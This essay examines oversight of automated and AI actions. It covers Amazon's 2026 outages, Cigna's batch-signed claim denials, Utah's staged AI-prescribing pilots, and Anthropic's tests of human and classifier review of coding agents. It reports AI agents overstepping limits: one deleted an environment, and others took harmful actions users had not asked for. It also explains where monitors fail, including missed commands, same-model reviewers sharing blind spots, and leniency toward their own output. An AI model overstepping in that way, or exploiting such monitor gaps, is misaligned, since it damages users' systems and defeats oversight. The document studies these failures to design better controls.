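On 2 March 2026, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. According to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*, an internal review found that the company's AI assistant Q was a primary contributor to the incident.

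Three days later, orders across Amazon's North American marketplaces fell 99%, and the company lost an estimated 6.3 million orders in a day. Someone had deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process, according to the Times of India's *Amazon orders 90-day reset, here's what the new policy means for engineers*, which relies on Business Insider's reporting.

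Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shopping site's technology, asked engineers to attend a 10 March meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting. The Financial Times also reported that the note required a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer.

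Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the outages discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Without the full note, outsiders cannot tell whether Treadwell announced a rule and dropped it, proposed one, or meant something narrower.

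There is better evidence for a 90-day programme of tighter review. Business Insider reported from internal documents that the programme covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers had to record each change in Amazon's approval tool, use automated checks of reliability rules and get two people to review the change. Directors and vice-presidents had to audit how their organisations changed production code. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the policy did not require senior sign-off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, disputing that detail but apparently accepting that the policy existed. The 90 days would have ended in early June, but there seems to be no public account of the results.

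Amazon's denial is compatible with this programme, because the reported rules applied to all changes to important systems, however engineers made them. Basing the rules on the system affected seems better than basing them on AI use. Software can check which system a change affects, but it cannot reliably detect whether an engineer typed in a change on an AI tool's advice. A rule for AI-assisted changes would also not have applied to the 5 March outage if, as Amazon says, only one of the outages involved AI.

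The two-person requirement was not entirely new. According to Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Treadwell said that in some failures, a requirement for two people to authorise code changes was either missing or bypassed. Engineers who can bypass the rule will probably do so when they are most rushed, so the deployment software should refuse any change that lacks both approvals.

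### How engineers review a change

In most software companies, an engineer proposes a change, automated tests run on it, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main copy of the code. A list of owners usually shows which team is responsible for each part of the code, and the review tool can require that team's approval. Settings need owners too, since one wrong setting can stop a service even if its code is correct.

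Two changes can each be correct on their own and still conflict. Version-control software, which tracks edits to the code, detects when two engineers have changed the same line, but it usually misses conflicts in meaning. Suppose one team starts storing delivery times in hours instead of days, while another builds a page that reads the same figure as days. Both reviewers may approve, and shoppers then see that a two-day delivery will take 48 days. To catch such conflicts, many teams use a merge queue, which tests each change together with the ones approved ahead of it, but it would catch this one only if a test checks the delivery time.

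Changes to live systems can also conflict after approval. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 began when two copies of an automated program updated the same internet address record. One copy checked that its version of the record was current, but was then delayed and replaced a newer version with its older one. The other copy then deleted the older version as out of date, which left the record empty. A reviewer could not have stepped in between the two actions, so the software needed to check, at the moment of writing, that it was not replacing a newer version with an older one.

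When a person reviews a change, at least one reviewer should come from the team that would bear the damage. If the delivery team's new feature could stop customers from checking out, the checkout team would get the emergency calls, so a checkout engineer has a reason to ask what happens if the change fails. That engineer is also less likely to rely on the same sources as the delivery team, such as the outdated wiki behind Amazon's AI-related outage.

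The affected team may reject changes too readily, because it gains little from a feature it did not ask for. It may also know too little about the code to find subtle errors. Having one reviewer from the affected team and one from the team making the change addresses both problems, provided that a manager above both teams can settle disagreements. If one team owns everything that a change could break, the second reviewer could be whoever will be on call when the change goes live. Reports about the 90-day programme do not specify which teams its two reviewers came from.

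### Senior sign-off and staged release

Even a good reviewer will miss some errors, so many companies also use staged release. They send a change to a small share of servers or customers, compare that group's errors and sales with the rest, and expand the release only if the figures look normal. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version when a figure crosses a set limit.

The orders lost to a bad change depend on how many orders normally arrive per hour, the share of customers affected and the time until rollback:

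lost orders ≈ orders per hour × share affected × hours until rollback

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the 5 March outage lasted six hours, which works out to about 1.05 million lost orders an hour. At that rate, the loss would have been about 2,600 orders if the same change had reached only 1% of customers and software had reversed it after 15 minutes.

Suppose instead that Amazon relied on a senior reviewer who stops 80% of such changes. Amazon would lose 6.3 million orders to each of the other 20%, for an average loss of 1.26 million orders per bad change. Staged release would do no better if its alarms missed 20% of bad changes. If Amazon used both controls and their misses were independent, only 4% of bad changes would reach everyone, and the average loss would fall to about 250,000 orders. Their misses are more likely to be independent than those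 of two reviewers, because the reviewer judges how a change looks while the alarms measure its effects.

Staged release also has weaknesses. Restoring an earlier version of the code does not bring back deleted data, and Treadwell's document mentioned data corruption that took hours to undo. A change that takes effect everywhere at once also cannot be tried on 1% of customers first. The document described updates that spread widely because control planes, the software that directs other systems, lacked suitable safeguards.

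Alarms can also fail along with the system they monitor. In December 2021, an automated program set off a surge of traffic in AWS's network. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) said the surge took the company's monitoring offline, which prolonged the outage. Rollback software should therefore treat missing data as a reason to stop.

For some dangerous commands, a fixed limit is better than either control. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) describes an outage that began when an engineer meant to remove a few servers but removed far too many because of a typo. Amazon then changed the tool so that it blocks any removal that would leave a system with too few servers. This limit works like the hard blocks in Citigroup's trading software, and it applies to AI agents as well as engineers.

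The table shows what each control might have done in the three outages.

| Outage | Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Two reviewers for any change | Staged release with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Kiro | Might have stopped the deletion, if the engineer was junior enough to need it | Would probably have stopped it, if the software enforced the rule | Little help once the agent had deleted the environment |
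| 2 March 2026, delivery times | Might have helped, if the reviewer questioned the AI tool's contribution | Might have helped, if one reviewer used other information | Would probably have limited the damage, if an alarm tracked delivery times |
| 5 March 2026, lost orders | Would not have applied, on Amazon's account | Would have given someone a chance to stop it, if the software enforced the rule | Would have limited the damage, if the change could go out in stages |

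Companies should probably release changes in stages by default and save senior reviewers for changes that software cannot reverse or release gradually. They have better reason to ask a senior engineer when a change deletes data than when an AI tool helped write it.

### Whether senior reviewers had time

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and announced about 16,000 more cuts in January 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the cuts, their units had to handle more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Its January notice does not give the number of senior engineers affected, and Roytburg describes the October cuts as mostly affecting middle managers.

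The volume of code was probably rising at the same time. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. In August 2026, Amazon's head of human resources described writing 100,000 lines of code with AI (Galetti, 2026, *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*). At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 250 hours to read them all, though code for a personal tool may not need a full review.

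Reviewers can quickly run out of time when AI tools increase the number of changes. Suppose three senior engineers review the work of nine colleagues, who each submit five changes a week, and a proper review takes 40 minutes. The 45 reviews take 30 hours, or ten hours for each senior engineer. If AI tools double the number of changes and one senior engineer leaves, the remaining two need 30 hours each. If they still have only ten hours each, they can spend about 13 minutes on each change. If both had to review every change, they would have less than seven minutes for each.

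Some evidence suggests that reviewers did feel this pressure. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Nolan also cites a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers, compared with 17% of junior ones, said that fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved by using it. The survey was not specific to Amazon, and one engineer's account does not show how common the problem was there.

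Brandwine argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do "a poor job", which is consistent with the approval fatigue in *Habituation at the Gate*. He prefers automated limits, narrow permissions and a named person who remains responsible for what an agent does. Amazon sells AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in customers requiring fewer approvals. His argument applies mainly to long streams of routine requests, so a company can accept it and still require two reviewers for the few changes that could stop all orders.

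Amazon has not said publicly how many changes each senior engineer reviewed, how long the reviews took or how many bad changes they stopped. Without these figures for the periods before and after the job cuts, nobody outside the company can tell whether a lack of time contributed to the outages. A count of completed reviews would not be enough, because a reviewer who approved 90 changes in 20 hours would have the same count as one who took 60 hours to read them properly. Terkowitz (2026), in a memo to Amazon's engineers titled *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", although he says they currently correlate well with useful results.

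## Cigna's claim denials and Utah's AI prescriptions: how much time a doctor's approval takes

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, took an average of 1.2 seconds to sign a denial of payment, according to internal company records. Since October 2026, Utah has been testing a system in which doctors check every prescription an AI writes for its first 100 patients, then check less as the AI's record grows.

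### How PxDx turned claims down

American insurers can refuse to pay for a test they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Normally a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff, decides. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost Cigna less than denying it.

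Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", let doctors issue these denials quickly. Staff listed tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justified each one, and software compared the codes on each claim with the list. If the codes matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If not, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

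One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna sent a letter with a medical director's signature, refusing to pay because the test was "not medically necessary".

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of the 320 hours a doctor would work in two months of 40 eight-hour days. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 78 doctors. Five minutes is an assumption, but even 30 seconds a claim would have taken 2,500 hours.

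An average can hide a lot of variation, and the doctors might have waved most claims through while studying the difficult ones. But there is a limit to how many they could have studied. If T is the time spent on a case, the share of cases that took at least t seconds cannot exceed the average divided by t:

P(T ≥ 300 seconds) ≤ 1.2 ÷ 300 = 0.4%

At most 1,200 of 300,000 claims could therefore have had five minutes, even if the doctors spent no time at all on the others.

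The work was also unevenly spread. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. A doctor spending five minutes on each claim could have handled about 3,840 in that time.

A decision made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file is good evidence that no review happened. A longer time is only weak evidence of a review, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. An organisation can measure time per decision without planting errors to test reviewers or knowing which decisions were right. It could start with the time log and investigate any reviewer whose average is too short for reading the evidence.

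### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give ProPublica more details. In a press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost procedures. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. The company also said that PxDx only sorts codes and doesn't use algorithms or AI.

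In a statement quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, Cigna said PxDx saves its medical directors' time for more complex reviews. It also said that a denial does not stop patients from getting care, because they have already had the test, and that it does not raise costs for those who use doctors in Cigna's network.

These points concern how much harm the denials did, not what the doctor's signature added. A better defence of PxDx would be that whoever wrote the list applied medical judgement then, so nobody needs to repeat it for every claim, as with software that pays invoices matching an approved order. But a list cannot easily cover every good reason for a test, and a missing match may mean only that the patient is unusual or the code was wrong. According to ProPublica, the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid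 automatically stop payment for wrongly coded claims but do not reject them on medical grounds. Cigna could likewise have stopped payment and asked the treating doctor for a reason before calling the test unnecessary.

That would have cost money. In an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it later did. It expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If ordinary processing had cost $200 a claim, the denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than they saved. The plan made financial sense only if the doctors spent very little time on each case.

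### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, along with three plaintiffs' other claims. It let the other three pursue claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that these claims survived because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary.

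In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna proposed, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), that the plaintiffs have until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were also testifying for a parallel case in Connecticut. The trial may establish what the doctors could see when they signed. ProPublica had to rely mostly on former employees for that information.

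### A reviewer on the insurer's payroll

Medical directors lack organisational independence, because the insurer pays them and benefits when they deny a claim. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report that pay depended on the scorecard, but doctors who know that managers track their speed have a reason not to open files, even if they care nothing about Cigna's profits.

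Van Terheyden's appeal suggests that more time would not always be enough. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. This was a poor reason to refuse the blood test, which was the way to document a deficiency. A reviewer outside Cigna then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have consulted the records and still reached the wrong answer. The outside reviewer may have done better by being independent or just by being more careful, and it is impossible to tell which from one case.

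The doctors' errors were also not independent of the software's. If the list omitted a valid reason for a test, every doctor who signed without opening the file would repeat the mistake.

Few patients would have exposed such mistakes by appealing. Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial, or 15,000 of 300,000. In a letter to Cigna, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, cited figures on a different set of denials, for procedures that needed approval beforehand. ProPublica reports that about 80% of those were overturned. That doesn't mean 80% of the 300,000 PxDx denials were mistakes, because the rate for PxDx could be quite different and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

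### What California now requires

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may do so. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

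This law includes the words "other software tool," so Cigna's argument about algorithms and AI is largely irrelevant under it. The law also covers reviews done after treatment, as PxDx reviews were. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly have considered the medical history behind each one.

But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload, and the deadlines in the same part of California's code push reviewers to go faster. The law also lets the insurer employ the reviewers and does not prohibit scoring them on speed. An insurer with too few doctors could give each file 20 seconds and claim that someone had reviewed it. Regulators may inspect the software, and they would learn more if they also asked for each reviewer's caseload and time per denial. The law would still not cover many employees, because federal law largely exempts employers that fund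 their own health plans from state insurance rules.

### Utah's three stages

Nolla Health's AI treats mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer health questions, and the AI can prescribe only from a set of preapproved topical treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients check in weekly, and those who do not improve go to a human clinician.

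The amount of review depends on how many patients the AI has treated. For the first 100, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes this stage as ending at the 500th patient. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes it as covering 500 patients, which would end it at the 600th. After the second stage, physicians check a weekly sample.

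In the first stage, each review protects a patient and helps show how often the AI is wrong. Doctors can then spend less time on each prescription because they know more about the AI's error rate. ProPublica reports no similar trial of PxDx, which would have required doctors to open the files for the first few hundred denials and count the mistakes.

### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of a clean record in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

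p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 cases, the rule gives about 3%. An AI that makes mistakes in 3% of prescriptions would complete the first stage without a mistake about once in 20 attempts, so a clean record cannot rule out that rate with 95% confidence. At that rate, the AI would make about 300 mistakes in its next 10,000 prescriptions.

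The rule also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, the possible error rate doubles.

| Cases without a detected error | Error rate still possible if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If the physicians approved prescriptions as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials, they would catch almost no errors, and any AI could get through 100 cases without a recorded mistake. A staged design therefore depends on slow, careful review at the start. Planting a few bad prescriptions among the first 100 would help, as would having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

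An error-free record overall may also be weak evidence that the AI treats unusual patients correctly. For example, doctors avoid prescribing some acne creams during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 100 would include about two of them. Even if the AI treated both correctly, its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 78%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78). An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, partly addresses this problem. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. After that, about 10% are randomly sampled.

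### When the record is not clean

Physicians will probably disagree with the AI at least once in Nolla's first 100 cases. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At exactly 96% agreement, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreements would be under 2%. After four disagreements in 100, the true disagreement rate could still be about 9%.

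Two good dermatologists may prefer different creams, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. But somebody has to decide which disagreements count and how many are too many. News accounts of Nolla's stages give patient numbers but no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce does set pass marks for another pilot, in which the company Legion's AI renews prescriptions. Legion can move to review afterwards only if physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and to monthly samples only if they agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000.

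Legion could pass the first test with four disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could then still be as high as about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 cases would lower that upper limit to about 1.6%. Limiting disagreements seems better than only counting patients, because the physicians have to keep reviewing if the record is poor. It also gives the company a reason to want the physicians to agree with the AI, so it matters who the physicians are.

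### Who checks Nolla's AI

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the physician team overseeing the pilot. Nolla can expand when physicians accept its AI's prescriptions, much as Cigna saved money when its directors accepted the software's denials. Even if Fadul is an excellent reviewer, the decision to loosen review should not rest on the judgement of people with that stake.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides some protection. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm its AI's output causes, so missed errors could be expensive for the company. The agreement also lets Nolla share data with outside auditors the state has vetted. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, which would be more useful if someone outside the company also judged a sample of the same cases.

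In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it about the earlier Doctronic pilot. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it vets each company's safety plan and consults practising specialists. The state says it included board members in the planning of Nolla's pilot.

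Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects more broadly that staged designs turn continuous human review into occasional review. This objection is stronger for automatic renewals of drugs whose side effects develop slowly than for acne creams, which patients can usually stop using if their skin becomes irritated. Requiring a physician to approve every cream indefinitely would also risk approval fatigue.

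The size of the weekly sample matters a lot in Nolla's third stage because, by the rule of three, physicians need about 300 cases without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%. At 30 cases a week, that takes ten weeks, and an update to the AI in that time could make the earlier cases poor evidence about the new version. Returning to physician approval before each prescription would be sensible after any major update, or when the sample contains more than a set number of errors. Nolla cannot loosen the written protocol alone, since all the parties, including the state, must sign any amendment.

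## People and AI models as reviewers of AI agents: two tests by Anthropic

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a test in which people stopped 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands, while an AI model stopped 89% of them. In December 2025, it had described a small shop where an AI manager approved about eight in nine of an AI shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers. The coding test is a good argument for letting AI models handle routine approvals, but the shop shows that an AI reviewer may add little when it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews.

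### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before most of these actions. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most of these decisions instead, allowing or blocking each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared the two modes.

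Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

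In the 1,053 cases, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue explains only a small part of this result. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so preventing fatigue might have raised the overall share caught only from 13.6% to about 17%. Some of the later decline may also reflect a change in who was still answering. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented after the fiftieth prompt unless Anthropic randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

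A bigger problem may be that the testers were not looking for danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players knew that some commands were threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of these, while testers in Anthropic's study missed 86%. The game used different commands and put players under time pressure, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they expect one.

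### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800, or 143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
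| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the person together stopped 943 dangerous commands, so adding the person raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If each session had 50 prompts, people would have answered more than 52,000 prompts to stop six dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

The gain is this small mainly because the testers missed most of the commands they should have refused, not because they missed the same ones as the classifier. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six, and the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%. The coincident-failure ratio, which compares joint misses with the number expected by chance, is about 1.1, close to the 1.0 that independence would give.

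A more attentive person who caught two-thirds of the 116 commands would raise the combined rate to about 96%, although the commands that the classifier misses may also be harder for people to catch.

A catch rate needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both figures for an earlier version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

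In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the change's shared history. The classifier has to infer from the conversation whether the request covered that, while the user already knows. A person could therefore help most by answering a specific question, such as "Did you mean to overwrite the shared history?", instead of approving a line of code.

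### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to run single commands.

This suggests asking for human approval when the agent proposes a plan, and leaving most individual steps to software. Users see the plan while they are still deciding what to do, and it describes the work in ordinary language. Reviewing plans also uses attention more efficiently. In ten minutes, a reviewer can spend ten seconds on each of 60 commands or five minutes on each of two plans.

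But a high rejection rate doesn't show that people catch danger in plans. Users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so many may have just wanted a different design. Nobody has reported a test with dangerous steps planted in plans, which would be the equivalent of the August study.

A plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*, one way of approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode. The classifier then has to catch any dangerous departure from the plan.

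Ordinary software could do part of this for the hospital group's agent. The finance director might approve a plan to buy the sterilising machine from a named supplier for at most £40,000. The payment system would then block payments to any other supplier or above that amount, without needing the director's approval for each step.

### How far the August study can be trusted

Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer without interruption. It had an outside vendor record the testers' decisions, but Anthropic chose what to compare and publish. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts do not make people safe, but he asked for more independent confirmation. He also pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

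The testers were not working on their own code either. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt and may know at once that a command would delete something important.

Anthropic's data from real use partly address this objection. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a harmful action that was as serious as deleting production data and that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

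Shares of flagged sessions also don't account for how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

Even after these results, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, much as Amazon required human sign-off on changes to its most important systems. The study shows that people do badly when they answer a long series of mostly harmless prompts. It did not test an experienced engineer who reviews one important change a day and knows what to look for.

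### When more review makes a system less safe

An organisation might respond to missed commands by sending more actions to people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how this could backfire. The simulation uses 125 actions, of which 83 are dangerous. Software scores the risk of each one and sends those above a threshold to a person. If C is the reviewer's capacity and ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

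r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Reliability falls to 60% at the 45th review and to its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

When the software sends all 125 actions to the reviewer, nearly half of the reviews happen at that minimum, and 57% of the dangerous actions get through. When it sends only the riskiest 80 (64%), 16 reviews happen at the minimum, and 42% of the dangerous actions get through. Some of these get through because nobody reviews them, but the reviewer catches more of the dangerous actions it does see, which more than makes up for the unreviewed ones.

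Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so these percentages are not predictions. In Anthropic's study, catch rates also fell as prompts accumulated, but from about 17% instead of 100%. A reviewer whose reliability falls with load will at some point do worse with more cases. An organisation cannot use the simulation to find that point, and would have to test its own reviewers with errors planted early and late in their shifts.

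AI review can reduce the load on people. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a system at OpenAI in which a separate agent reviews a coding agent's actions when they would leave its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. In their illustration, the coding agent takes 10,000 actions and 720 need review. The reviewing agent approves 713 and rejects seven. The coding agent finds a safer way to continue in four of the seven rejected cases, so only three reach a person.

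A person can easily review three cases carefully, but never sees the 713 approvals. In tests, OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial examples of agents overstepping their instructions, so about one in ten would have gone ahead. Some of the time saved would be well spent checking a sample of the AI reviewer's approvals.

### The shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tested a different kind of AI reviewer in a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of them Anthropic employees. In an earlier phase it had lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to give them discounts and free items. For the second phase, the company added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

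According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the manager refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund costs the shop more than a discount on the same item because it gives up the whole price. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10, at a total cost of $300. Cutting the discounts by 80% and tripling the refunds would raise the cost to $340. The manager seemed stricter to anyone who looked only at discounts. A limit on the total value of all concessions would have exposed the problem, just as running totals are used to detect split purchases.

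The manager and the shopkeeper ran on "the same underlying model", and Anthropic says they had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and the manager cancelled the deal.

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' bad decisions came from their training to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Adding a manager with the same training would not remove that tendency, even if the manager had stern instructions about profit. Other companies also train their models to be helpful, so using a competitor's model might not remove it either.

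The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. It gives more credit to fixed procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a separate agent for custom clothing also worked well, apparently because it gave each agent a clearer job. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to confirm every purchase.

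This experiment was informal. The models, tools and instructions changed along the way, and customers enjoyed tricking the agents. The approval rate alone does not prove that the manager was a poor reviewer, because Anthropic has not said how many of the 800 approvals were mistakes, and some refunds were presumably fair. The rise in refunds and the onion contract are better evidence of poor reviewing.

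### Why the same model can give different results

A shared model does not fully explain the manager's failure, because Claude Code's classifier can also run on the same model as the agent it reviews. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier, and programmers can also use it as their coding agent. If the default is unavailable, the classifier usually falls back to the model the session is already using.

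Unlike the shop's manager, the classifier has no sales targets. It follows written rules on what to block. It receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The shop's manager, in contrast, discussed strategy with Claudius and sometimes chatted with it all night.

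*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this separation matters. The researchers asked ten AI models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, and changed only where an action appeared. Models tended to be more lenient when it appeared as their own earlier output in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve insecure code. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect, so the remedy is to start a new conversation rather than hide the author's name.

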